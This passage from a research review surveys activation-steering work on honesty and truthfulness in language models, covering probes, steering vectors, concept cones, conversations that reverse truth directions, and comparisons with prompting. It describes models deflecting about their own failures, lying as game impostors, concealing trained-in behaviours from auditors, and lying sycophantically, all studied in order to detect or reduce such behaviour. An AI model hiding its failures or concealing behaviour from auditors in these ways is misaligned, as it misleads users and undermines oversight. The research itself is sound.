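Fourteen of the directions were each specific to one dataset, and one was general. The specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both changes are small. If the model gave the correct answer ten times the probability of the wrong one, an average specific direction would raise that ratio to about 10.5, and the general direction would lower it to about 9.3.

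The specific directions also did not correct mistakes. In the tenth of questions where the model did worst, it preferred the wrong answer, and steering had little effect. The effects were largest in the tenth where the model was already most confident in the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers. The test also only required the model to prefer the right name to an arbitrary one, which is much easier than producing the right name.

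The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable and left the correct one almost unchanged. The general direction made both answers more probable, but raised the probability of the wrong one more.

As Ying and colleagues point out, the specific directions have an advantage on SimpleQA because several of them came from datasets of facts. The general direction was also fitted to data on sycophantic lying, and the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. The experiment shows that the general direction was worse for factual recall, but it doesn't test whether that direction would make a model less sycophantic.

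Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering. The effects may also have been weak because they steered with the weights of trained probes. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, a probe's weights moved the model's verdict far less than a difference of means from the same data. This wouldn't explain why the specific directions helped and the general one did harm, because all of them were probe weights, but a better-built general vector might have done better. With effects this small, a comparison with random vectors would also have been useful, but the paper reports none.

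### One honesty direction in four new settings

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) got much better results with a single direction for honesty. The direction was built from 50 scenarios in which the model has done something wrong, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation), which are identical except that one ends with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with an instruction to deflect. The model answered under both prompts, and a probe learned to separate the truthful answers from the deflecting ones by their average activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between the two sets' mean activations,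 with an average cosine of 0.94 across layers.

Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of using this direction. *Uniform steering* adds the same vector to every token. The other two methods leave a token alone unless its projection $\rho$ onto the direction falls below the probe's threshold $m$, on the dishonest side:

$$\text{target: } \rho' = \mu^{+}+\alpha\sigma^{+}\qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } \rho' = \rho + 2\alpha(m-\rho)$$

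Here $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest answers' projections. The target method moves every dishonest token to the same value, while the mirror method moves a token further the more dishonest it looks. If $m = 0$, the mirror method at strength 1 moves a token at −3 to 3. At strength 4, which the researchers chose for honesty, it moves that token to 21, but moves a token at −0.1 only to 0.7.

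The target method used a strength of 36, so it moved tokens 36 standard deviations past the average honest answer. This somewhat exaggerates the distance, because the standard deviation was measured on averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do, but selective steering still makes large changes to the tokens it selects.

The researchers tested the methods at layer 26 on 112 new scenarios, all with the instruction to deflect. Another language model scored the honesty of each answer from 0 to 100. The average score was 24 without steering, 75 with uniform steering, 77 with the target method and 62 with the mirror method. With the instruction to be truthful and no steering, the average was 93.

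They then applied the same direction in four settings unlike the training scenarios:

| Setting | Measure | No steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honest answers under pressure | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us | Games won by the honest team | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench | Hidden behaviours discovered | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| Model fine-tuned on risky financial data | Honest answers on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

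Among Us is a game in which two impostors have to lie to the other players to win, and the researchers steered only the impostors. In AuditBench, an investigating AI agent tries to uncover a behaviour that a model has learned to conceal. Honesty steering was one of the agent's tools, and the range in the table covers both steering methods and two groups of models. In the last setting, the model had been trained further on narrow, harmful data, which made it misbehave much more widely. The vector came from the model before that training and still worked afterwards.

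The results for MASK and Among Us also held up in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. This is the strongest evidence so far that one direction can steer honesty across several causes of dishonesty, although some of the numbers should be given less weight.

In tests by Herbster and colleagues, the target method lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 82.2% to 65.8%. This contradicts their claim that their selective methods do not measurably reduce the model's abilities, which is their basis for attributing the impostors' losses to honesty. A less capable impostor would lose more games even if it were no more honest. The mirror method lowered MMLU accuracy by only about three points, so its 80% result is better evidence of the effect of honesty. The target method did so much damage because it applied a large, unnecessary correction to the many ordinary pieces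 of text that fell on the dishonest side of the threshold.

It is also unclear how much of the vector's effect comes from making the model honest and how much from weakening an instruction to lie. The figures above come from steering every token, including the prompt's. When the researchers steered only the tokens the model generated, honesty in the 112 scenarios rose from 24 to no more than 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to answer. This could explain much of the gain on MASK, where the pressure to lie also comes from the prompt. It fits AuditBench less well, because those models learned to conceal their behaviour in training.

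Steering with the vector only partly reversed the effects of the harmful training on the fine-tuned model. Honesty on MASK rose above its original level of 56.3%, but the share of misaligned answers, which had been zero before that training, fell only from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

### Spreading the vector over many layers

Earlier results on MASK were more modest and depended heavily on where researchers added the vector. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, built contrast pairs from instructions to act as if honest or dishonest. At each layer, their steering direction was the main direction of variation among the pair differences. Instead of choosing one layer, they steered all of them, with a strength at layer $\ell$ of

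$$\alpha_\ell=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is a bell curve over the layers. It peaks at layer $\mu$, near the middle of the model, and $\sigma$ sets its width. The table gives the resulting honesty scores on MASK as percentages.

| Model | No steering | Best single layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
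| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

The bell curve did best in six of the seven models. Steering a single layer made the two larger Qwen models less honest, even though the researchers had searched for the best layer and strength on a quarter of the benchmark. They reported scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter, so the gains may be slightly inflated.

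The total amount of steering doesn't explain the difference. Góral and colleagues applied the same total to Llama 3.1 8B but distributed it differently across layers. Spreading it evenly over all layers gave a score of 24.3, and concentrating it in a band around the best single layer gave 11.9, well below the score without steering. A steering experiment may therefore fail because of a poor choice of layers, even if the model has an honesty direction.

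Even so, no model in this study gave honest answers more than 41% of the time. Herbster and colleagues got much larger gains from steering a single layer, which they credit to their contrast data and a thorough search for the layer. Their model was also many times larger, so we can't tell from these two studies whether the larger gains came from the data, the search or the model's size.

### Honesty and accuracy as separate targets

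MASK compares a model's statements with its own beliefs, so a steering vector can raise the score without making any belief more correct. Suppose a model internally represents as true the misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. An ideal honesty vector would make the model state this misconception more consistently. An ideal accuracy vector would make it give the right answer instead, which is possible only if the model has stored that answer somewhere.

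Herbster and colleagues' results show that a model can become more honest without becoming more accurate. The target method raised honesty on MASK by almost 28 points and lowered accuracy on MMLU by 16. The mirror method avoided most of that loss, so greater honesty doesn't require it, but neither method improved accuracy. This is unsurprising because the system prompt in their training scenarios describes exactly what the model did wrong, so honest and dishonest answers differ in what the model discloses, and neither depends on its knowledge of the world.

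This removes much of the conflict with Ying and colleagues. Their general direction failed to improve the choice between factual answers, while Herbster and colleagues' direction made a model disclose what it had reason to hide, and neither group ran the other's test. Herbster and colleagues also didn't test sycophancy, the kind of lie that probes for the other types of truth failed to detect, so their four settings don't establish that one direction covers every form of dishonesty.

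### Many directions that change a verdict

More than one vector may be able to change a model's verdict. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for concept cones for truth, in which every direction has the same effect. They gave models short statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and asked for "Yes" if the statement was true and "No" if it was false. They used gradient descent to find perpendicular vectors that met three conditions. Adding the vector to a false statement's activations should produce "Yes". Removing it from a true statement's activations, at every layer and token, should produce "No". Removing it should also leave the model's replies to unrelated instructions almost unchanged.

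To test a cone, Yu and colleagues drew 64 random combinations of its vectors, with no negative coefficients, and removed each from the activations. The table shows the average rate at which this made correct answers incorrect.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
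| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the three larger models, almost any direction in a five-dimensional cone reversed the answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference of means captures only one part of a richer truth subspace. As evidence, they report that in Gemma 2 9B the first vector of each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, while the others had cosines of around a billionth. Chance would not bring vectors this close to perpendicular, even in thousands of dimensions, so the search procedure probably imposed these right angles, and they are therefore not evidence about how the model stores truth.

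A more serious problem is that a vector that merely made the model say "Yes" would satisfy the first two conditions. Adding it to a false statement would produce "Yes", and removing it from a true one could produce "No", without changing how the model represents the statement. The third condition doesn't exclude such a vector, because most unrelated instructions don't call for a yes or a no. Yu and colleagues found that using other answer words, such as "true" and "false", made no significant difference, and that models free to use any word sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". So the vectors don't just promote one English word, but they might still promote agreement in general.

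Reversing the instruction would help show whether a vector represents truth or agreement. If the model had to answer "Yes" to false statements, adding a truth vector to a false statement should produce "No", while an agreement vector would still produce "Yes". Without such a test, the cones show that many directions can change a yes-or-no answer, but not how many of them concern truth.

### Style vectors that make answers less truthful

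Steering vectors meant to change something else can also change truthfulness. In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat to write like Shakespeare or like *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. When asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans, a model steered toward Shakespeare's style answered that parrots and magpies have some skill in arithmetic.

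In Chinese, the unsteered model gave answers that were both truthful and informative to 68% of TruthfulQA questions. Steering it toward the novel's style lowered this to 29% with the contrast-pair method of Panickssery and colleagues, and to 10% with inference-time intervention adapted to style. The reported shares are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests the test had only 72 questions, but drops this large are well beyond sampling error.

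To explain them, Shen and colleagues compared two differences in mean activations in each attention head, between stylised and ordinary answers and between truthful and untruthful answers. The two were more closely aligned in heads where a probe could read both style and truth than in other heads, and this gap was moderate and statistically significant (p = 0.01). Steering those heads toward a Shakespearean style also shifts activations partly along the truth direction, toward either truthful or untruthful answers.

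To fix this, they remove the main style directions from the truth differences before building the truth vectors, then add separate style and truth vectors. This brought the Chinese score back to 50%, compared with 32% without the separation step. The improvement supports their explanation, but even the best version scored well below the unsteered model.

### Conversations that reverse a direction

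So far, each study has treated its direction as having a fixed meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a conversation can move a true answer to the false side of a direction. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and wrote yes-or-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the factual answer. They gave the model each question with both answers in turn, recorded the activation at the answer token, and trained a linear probe to recognise the factual one. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, their measure is

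$$\text{margin}=\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the factual answer and $a_i^-$ the other one. A negative margin means that the probe tends to score the wrong answers higher.

A user first told the model that it was opposite day, and the model gave absurd answers to two example questions. The margin for basic scientific facts then became negative, and a direction for ethical judgements also reversed.

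The probe may have learned only which answer suits the situation, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day conversation, always labelled by the real facts. They used this more robust direction for the main experiments.

In those experiments, Gemma processed two conversations that other models had produced, as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and eventually called itself a god. In both cases, the margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed in much the same way, as the accuracies below show.

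| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The answer key marks a denial of consciousness as factual, which some would dispute. That objection applies less to the chakras conversation, where the effect was larger.

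Several variations help explain the reversal. A conversation that Gemma took part in had a similar effect to the replayed one. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and a story about a language model gaining consciousness shifted it only somewhat more.

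Lampinen and colleagues also partly undid the reversal by adding one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved back toward the facts but did not become positive. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same reversals more weakly, and the 4-billion-parameter model changed little.

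Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play. In their view, a conversation gives the model a role, and its representations reorganise to suit that role, without any deeper change in what the model knows or believes. This interpretation fits well with both the rapid swings in the argument and the weak effect of stories, which describe strange events without making the model claim that they happened.

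The experiments don't show that every truth direction reverses. The more robust probe's training data included only one kind of reversed conversation, and Ying and colleagues' results suggest that more varied data can reveal directions that a narrower dataset misses. A probe trained on dozens of role-plays might find a direction that consistently tracks the facts. Finding one without labels looks harder, since CCS, the search based on consistency between answers, often did worse than chance after a long conversation, even on general facts.

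Lampinen and colleagues tested whether steering along a direction has the opposite effect after a conversation reverses that direction. They used a different direction from the one in their main experiments, where the activations come after the answer, too late to influence it. They trained a probe on the token *before* the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes", and steered along its direction. With no conversation beforehand, this pushed the model toward "yes" on questions about both chakras and consciousness. After the chakras conversation, the same push made the model more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed the model toward "yes" on questions about consciousness.

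A fixed vector can have opposite effects in different conversations because later layers combine it with the rest of the context. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's tendency to say "yes" is $c \times s$, where $s$ is the activation's component along the steered direction and $c$ is 1 in an ordinary conversation and −1 in one that calls for reversed answers. Adding any positive amount to $s$ then raises the tendency in the first conversation and lowers it by the same amount in the second.

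Lampinen and colleagues caution that the steering results do not show that the factuality direction causes the model's answers, because the steered direction isn't the one whose margin reversed. They add that asking a test question may itself change the role the model is playing. They studied only a few conversations and haven't identified the mechanism behind the changes.

Steering can also work in long conversations. In 20 of Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, a simulated user questioned the model over five turns about a failure it had been instructed to hide, and all three steering methods kept it about as honest as a model told to be honest. The model in those scenarios was hiding facts stated plainly in its prompt, whereas in the chakras conversation it had spent several turns asserting falsehoods as a character who believes them.

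## How reliably one vector steers other behaviours

Steering with a single vector made models more honest in some experiments but did little or nothing to improve truthfulness in others. These mixed results may not be peculiar to truth, since researchers have used the same method on hundreds of other behaviours and found many of the same problems.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured effects on individual inputs. They applied the contrast-pair method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about personality traits and attitudes, but also including TruthfulQA and a test of sycophancy. For each question, they calculated the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for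 the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They defined *steerability* as the slope of the best-fit line when these differences are plotted against steering strength. If the difference is −2 at strength −1, 0 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, steerability is 2. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half of the inputs, meaning that the vector had the reverse of its intended effect on them. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would give the same figure, because it would move about as many inputs one way as the other. But some datasets had two distinct clusters of inputs, which suggests that the vector consistently affected something other than the behaviour.

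The answer format explained part of the variation in how well a vector worked across inputs. Some vectors worked much better when the answer showing the behaviour was "Yes" rather than "No", or was labelled A rather than B, and the letter that worked better differed between datasets. These biases remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the training pairs across the options, so averaging should have cancelled any fixed difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No". Later layers may respond differently to the same steering vector depending on which option shows the behaviour. The biases explained a large share of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

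When steering worked well on a dataset in Llama 2 7B, it usually worked well in Qwen 1.5 14B too (a rank correlation of 0.77). How well steering works therefore depends largely on the dataset, which could mean the behaviour itself or the wording of the questions about it.

Vectors also mostly still worked when the prompt changed. The researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and steerability with and without them had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Transfer tended to be worse when the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, although this relationship was weak. This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

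### What predicts success

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that would predict whether a vector will work. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets, using 250 training pairs for each vector. Steering raised the score of the intended answer on average, but lowered it for about a third of the inputs. That share, which includes drops too small to change the model's answer, ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

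Steering worked better in datasets whose pair differences aligned with the steering vector, and in those where the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped little along it. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, covers largely the same experiments and includes lengths from which we can estimate the agreement. Suppose every pair difference $\eta_i$ has length $L$, and their average $v$ has a mean cosine of $\bar c$ with them. Then

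$$\lVert v\rVert^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\eta_i^{\top}v=L\,\lVert v\rVert\,\bar c\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{L}{\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{1}{\bar c}$$

The thesis found that a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. Lengths varied fairly little within a dataset, so these ratios correspond to mean cosines between pair differences and the steering vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical pair difference is about 60 degrees from the steering vector, compared with 45 degrees in the invented example of affirmative and negated statements.

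Agreement and steerability are linked partly because agreement affects the vector's length. When pair differences disagree, they partly cancel in the average, and the resulting shorter vector has less effect at the same steering strength. Raising the strength might therefore correct a low slope. Vector length doesn't explain why some inputs move the wrong way, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its direction.

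Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors on six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets included the five types of truth that Ying and colleagues had assembled, so truthfulness can be compared directly with other behaviours. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{+}+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-}}$$

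where $\Sigma^{+}$ and $\Sigma^{-}$ are the covariance matrices of the activations with and without the behaviour. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the variances of all the coordinates. A high ratio means that the two groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each. The table gives the range across the six models of each measure's correlation with steerability.

| Datasets | Signal-to-noise ratio | Agreement among pair differences | Intrinsic dimension of pair differences |
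|---|---|---|---|
| 26 on personality | 0.58 to 0.81 | 0.52 to 0.80 | −0.29 to −0.07 |
| 7 on safety | 0.77 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.62 |
| 5 on truthfulness | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.19 to 0.55 |

The same two measures predict how well truthfulness can be steered about as accurately as they do for other behaviours. With only five truth datasets, much of that correlation must come from comparing layers within a dataset. The outcome is also the score of a multiple-choice option, which differs from a model giving true answers in its own words.

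Bhattarai and Alhanai found that, on the personality datasets, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, with one of the six models as an exception. They were testing whether the correlation arises automatically because the length of $v$ appears in the ratio's numerator and also affects the slope.

They also built artificial activations for which they knew the behaviour's true direction. In these activations, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. This supports the idea that a low ratio is a sign of a poor match. But the simulation gave each behaviour exactly one true direction, so it can't show what a low ratio means for a behaviour that has several.

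### Why pair differences disagree

Pair differences would disagree if the concept were composite, but incidental differences between the two answers in each pair could also explain all of the disagreement. A mean cosine of 0.25 would require the incidental part of each difference to be about 3.9 times as long as the part all pairs share. If the incidental parts are unrelated, averaging over 250 pairs shrinks them to about a quarter of the shared part's length. The resulting vector would still have a cosine of 0.97 with the ideal one and should steer well.

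Imprecise estimation doesn't seem to be the main reason steering vectors work poorly on the least steerable datasets. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs in most datasets. The larger set contained the smaller one, which raises the similarity slightly, but collecting more pairs still would not have changed these vectors much.

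Unreliable steering still has several possible explanations. Different inputs may need different vectors, as they would for a composite concept. Another feature may accompany the behaviour in most of the pairs used to build the vector, so averaging does not remove it. The model may barely represent the behaviour at the chosen layer. Tan and colleagues suggested that the data may be poor or insufficient, that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or that it may treat the behaviour as several separate ones, but they did not test these ideas.

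The multiple-choice format itself makes the pair differences disagree more. When a researcher records activations at the answer letter, every pair difference includes the difference between "A" and "B", whose sign depends on which letter matches the behaviour. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Agreement rose sharply when they left the answer off and instead began one prompt in each pair with an instruction to show the behaviour and the other with an instruction to avoid it. With two of these prompt types, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to produce a vector whose cosine similarity to the full-data vector was above 0.95.

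Yet no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. The agreement probably rose because every pair contained much the same two instructions, which added much the same component to every difference. So agreement helps predict which behaviours can be steered well when the prompt format stays fixed, but a researcher can raise it without improving the vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the pair differences, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the differences vary and looks like a more direct sign of a composite concept. They found it a weak predictor whose sign changed between families of datasets. This is little evidence against composite concepts, because the estimate also counts incidental variation and relies on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If affirmative and negated statements formed two tight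 clusters of differences, most points would have both neighbours in their own cluster, so having two clusters instead of one would hardly affect the estimate.

The thesis leaves open whether behaviours can be easy to read from activations even when they are hard to steer. Its trained linear classifiers separated the activations perfectly, even for datasets where steering did poorly, but each classifier was scored on the same 1,000 activations it was trained on. An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, and with more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Answering the question would require scoring the classifiers on activations held back from training.

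### Different vectors with the same average effect

The results from the seven prompt types also suggest that a vector can steer a behaviour without being the single direction that represents it. Vectors made for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 with one another, yet their average effects were similar. This is consistent with Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about non-identifiability, which holds that two vectors steer identically if they differ only in ways that later layers ignore. A researcher who had tried only one prompt type would have found a working vector and might have concluded that it was the only direction for the behaviour.

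But the thesis found that these vectors were not interchangeable, because their effects agreed much less on individual inputs than across whole datasets. Vectors trained with five worked examples in the prompt even tended to work well on inputs where many of the others worked badly, and vice versa. Two vectors can thus have the same average effect while succeeding on different inputs. If the difference between them had no effect on later layers, their effects would match on every input. Most claims that several vectors are equivalent rest on average scores, which can't distinguish these two cases.

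Descriptions of refusal have changed in a similar way. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal. Braun and colleagues list this result with those on truthfulness and sentiment as support for steering with one vector. A year later, Wollschläger and colleagues described refusal using cones, which contain many directions. The two accounts are compatible, because a researcher who tests only one direction from a cone will see it work without learning whether others do too.

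The extraction method also hides the number of directions, because a difference of means always gives one vector, even if many others would have worked. Abdullaev and colleagues found that the activations of harmful prompts cluster by type, which is a reason to think that the average blends several displacements for refusal, as it may for truth.

### Steering compared with prompting

A vector that works is only useful if it works better than asking the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison for 500 concepts at each of four locations in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, and they range from the Golden Gate Bridge to code with syntax errors. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept ($c$), for relevance to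 the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/r+1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and any zero makes the overall score zero. A vector therefore scores zero if it adds the concept but the text no longer answers the question. *AxBench* also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
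|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means and the probe detect concepts equally well, but steering with the probe's weights works less than half as well as steering with the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark found the same contrast for truth, and here it holds on average over hundreds of concepts. This would be expected if the vector used to detect a concept differs from the one the model uses to store it.

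Herbster and colleagues' model was also more honest when instructed to report truthfully than when steered, although in the steering test it had been instructed to deflect. Prompting has an advantage in such comparisons because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But prompting may be unavailable where honesty matters most, for example when someone else writes the prompt and wants the model to lie.

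In *AxBench*, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contain a concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote those that don't, in response to other instructions. The difference of means therefore included differences between the two models' writing, which put the method at a disadvantage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, removed this problem by having one model write both answers to each instruction. In the smaller Gemma model, the difference of means still raised the concept score by only 0.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting. It also lowered fluency by 0.26 points, whereas prompting barely affected fluency. Badly matched data therefore can't be the main reason the difference of means performs poorly.

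The low score for sparse autoencoders depended partly on which features Wu and colleagues chose. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected features by how well their activity matched the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Their features came close to LoRA's score, but not to prompting's.

### How far one trained vector can go

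A difference of means is computed without measuring how the vector affects the model's output. Researchers can instead train a vector by adding it to the activations, measuring the result and adjusting the vector to improve that result. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained vectors on preferences between answers. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained theirs to reproduce the activations that a steering prompt causes. The table compares *AxBench* scores at layer 20. Every method except prompting adds a vector that is the same for all inputs.

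| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector trained on preferences | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Vector trained to imitate a prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| The same, with a separate vector in every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

In the larger model, replacing one constant vector with another at the same layer nearly triples the score. Difference-of-means steering therefore fails in large part because it does not find a good vector, and a low score does not show that no single vector would work. Steering with a vector in every layer roughly matches prompting in the larger model and outperforms it in the smaller one.

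The gains also extend to behaviours closer to truthfulness, though not in every model. Heyman and Vandeputte steered models toward being evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts, and adjusted the strength until the answers scored 80 out of 100 for coherence. In Llama 3.2 3B, the imitation vector reached an average trait score of 79, compared with 46 for the difference of means. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 89 and 50. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference of means did slightly better, at 75 compared with 72.

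To see what a constant vector misses, researchers measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations on each token of the same reply. A prompt for sycophancy changed the activations a lot on some tokens and very little on others, whereas a constant vector shifts them equally on every token. In the layer where it was added, a single constant vector left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did. Later layers partly corrected this. The model can evidently compensate for shifts of the wrong size on many tokens, which may explain why crude vectors work as often as they do.

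In tests on formatting instructions, a single constant vector, trained to make the desired replies more probable, raised the share of correct replies in Gemma 2 9B only from 11.4% to 13.4%, while prompting reached 85.7%. Some of these instructions include a value, such as the number of sections to write, and a constant vector for "several sections" can't produce two sections for one request and three for another. These instructions account for only part of the shortfall, since one vector in one layer may also be too weak for the others.

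Training a vector to steer can make it worse at detecting concepts. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* found that vectors trained to predict text detected concepts better than its preference-trained vectors but steered less well. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case with a trained add-on called a shift adapter. On Gemma 2 2B, the adapter reached a steering score of 0.867, close to LoRA's 0.914 in the same experiment. As a probe, it had an AUROC of only 0.571, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Raising the learning rate had improved its steering but lowered its AUROC from 0.607 to 0.571.

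A probe can thus detect a concept almost perfectly but hardly steer it, and an intervention that steers well may hardly detect the concept. A weak steering effect is therefore poor evidence against a truth direction, and a strong one gives little evidence about where the model stores truth.

### Side effects when steering succeeds

*AxBench* measures only relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusal and truthfulness, and applied them to 23 methods on two Gemma models. They compared the unweighted average of eleven measures of damage with how strongly each method expressed the concept. Damage generally grew with steering strength. No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more damage, not even Heyman and Vandeputte's best method, which varies the strength from token to token and beats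 prompting on *AxBench*. Methods with trained vectors generally did less damage for the same effect than methods that only average activations.

At low strengths, steering sometimes improved a measure unrelated to the concept, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. If steering only disturbed the activations in a general way, both directions would have about the same effect. These side effects therefore depend on what the vector represents, as Ong and colleagues' comparison with random vectors also suggested.

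Side effects also grew when the inputs changed. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English text and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller Gemma model, the difference-of-means vector raised the concept score by 0.31 points in both English and the other languages. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The concept score alone would not have shown these larger losses.

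## Steering with several directions or along curves

A constant vector pushes every input in the same direction. Researchers have tried computing a separate vector for each input, replacing the vector with a filter that acts on many directions, steering different concepts in different parts of the model, and moving activations along a curve. Most of these methods beat a simple vector in at least one test, but the tests often favoured the new method, and few concerned truthfulness.

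### A different average for each input

When inputs need different displacements, the average over all contrast pairs may suit none of them. Rajendran and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the pairs that most resemble the input. Their steering vector for an input $x$ is

$$\eta(x)=\sum_i \big(\lambda(x)^{\top}\lambda(c_i)\big)\,\eta_i$$

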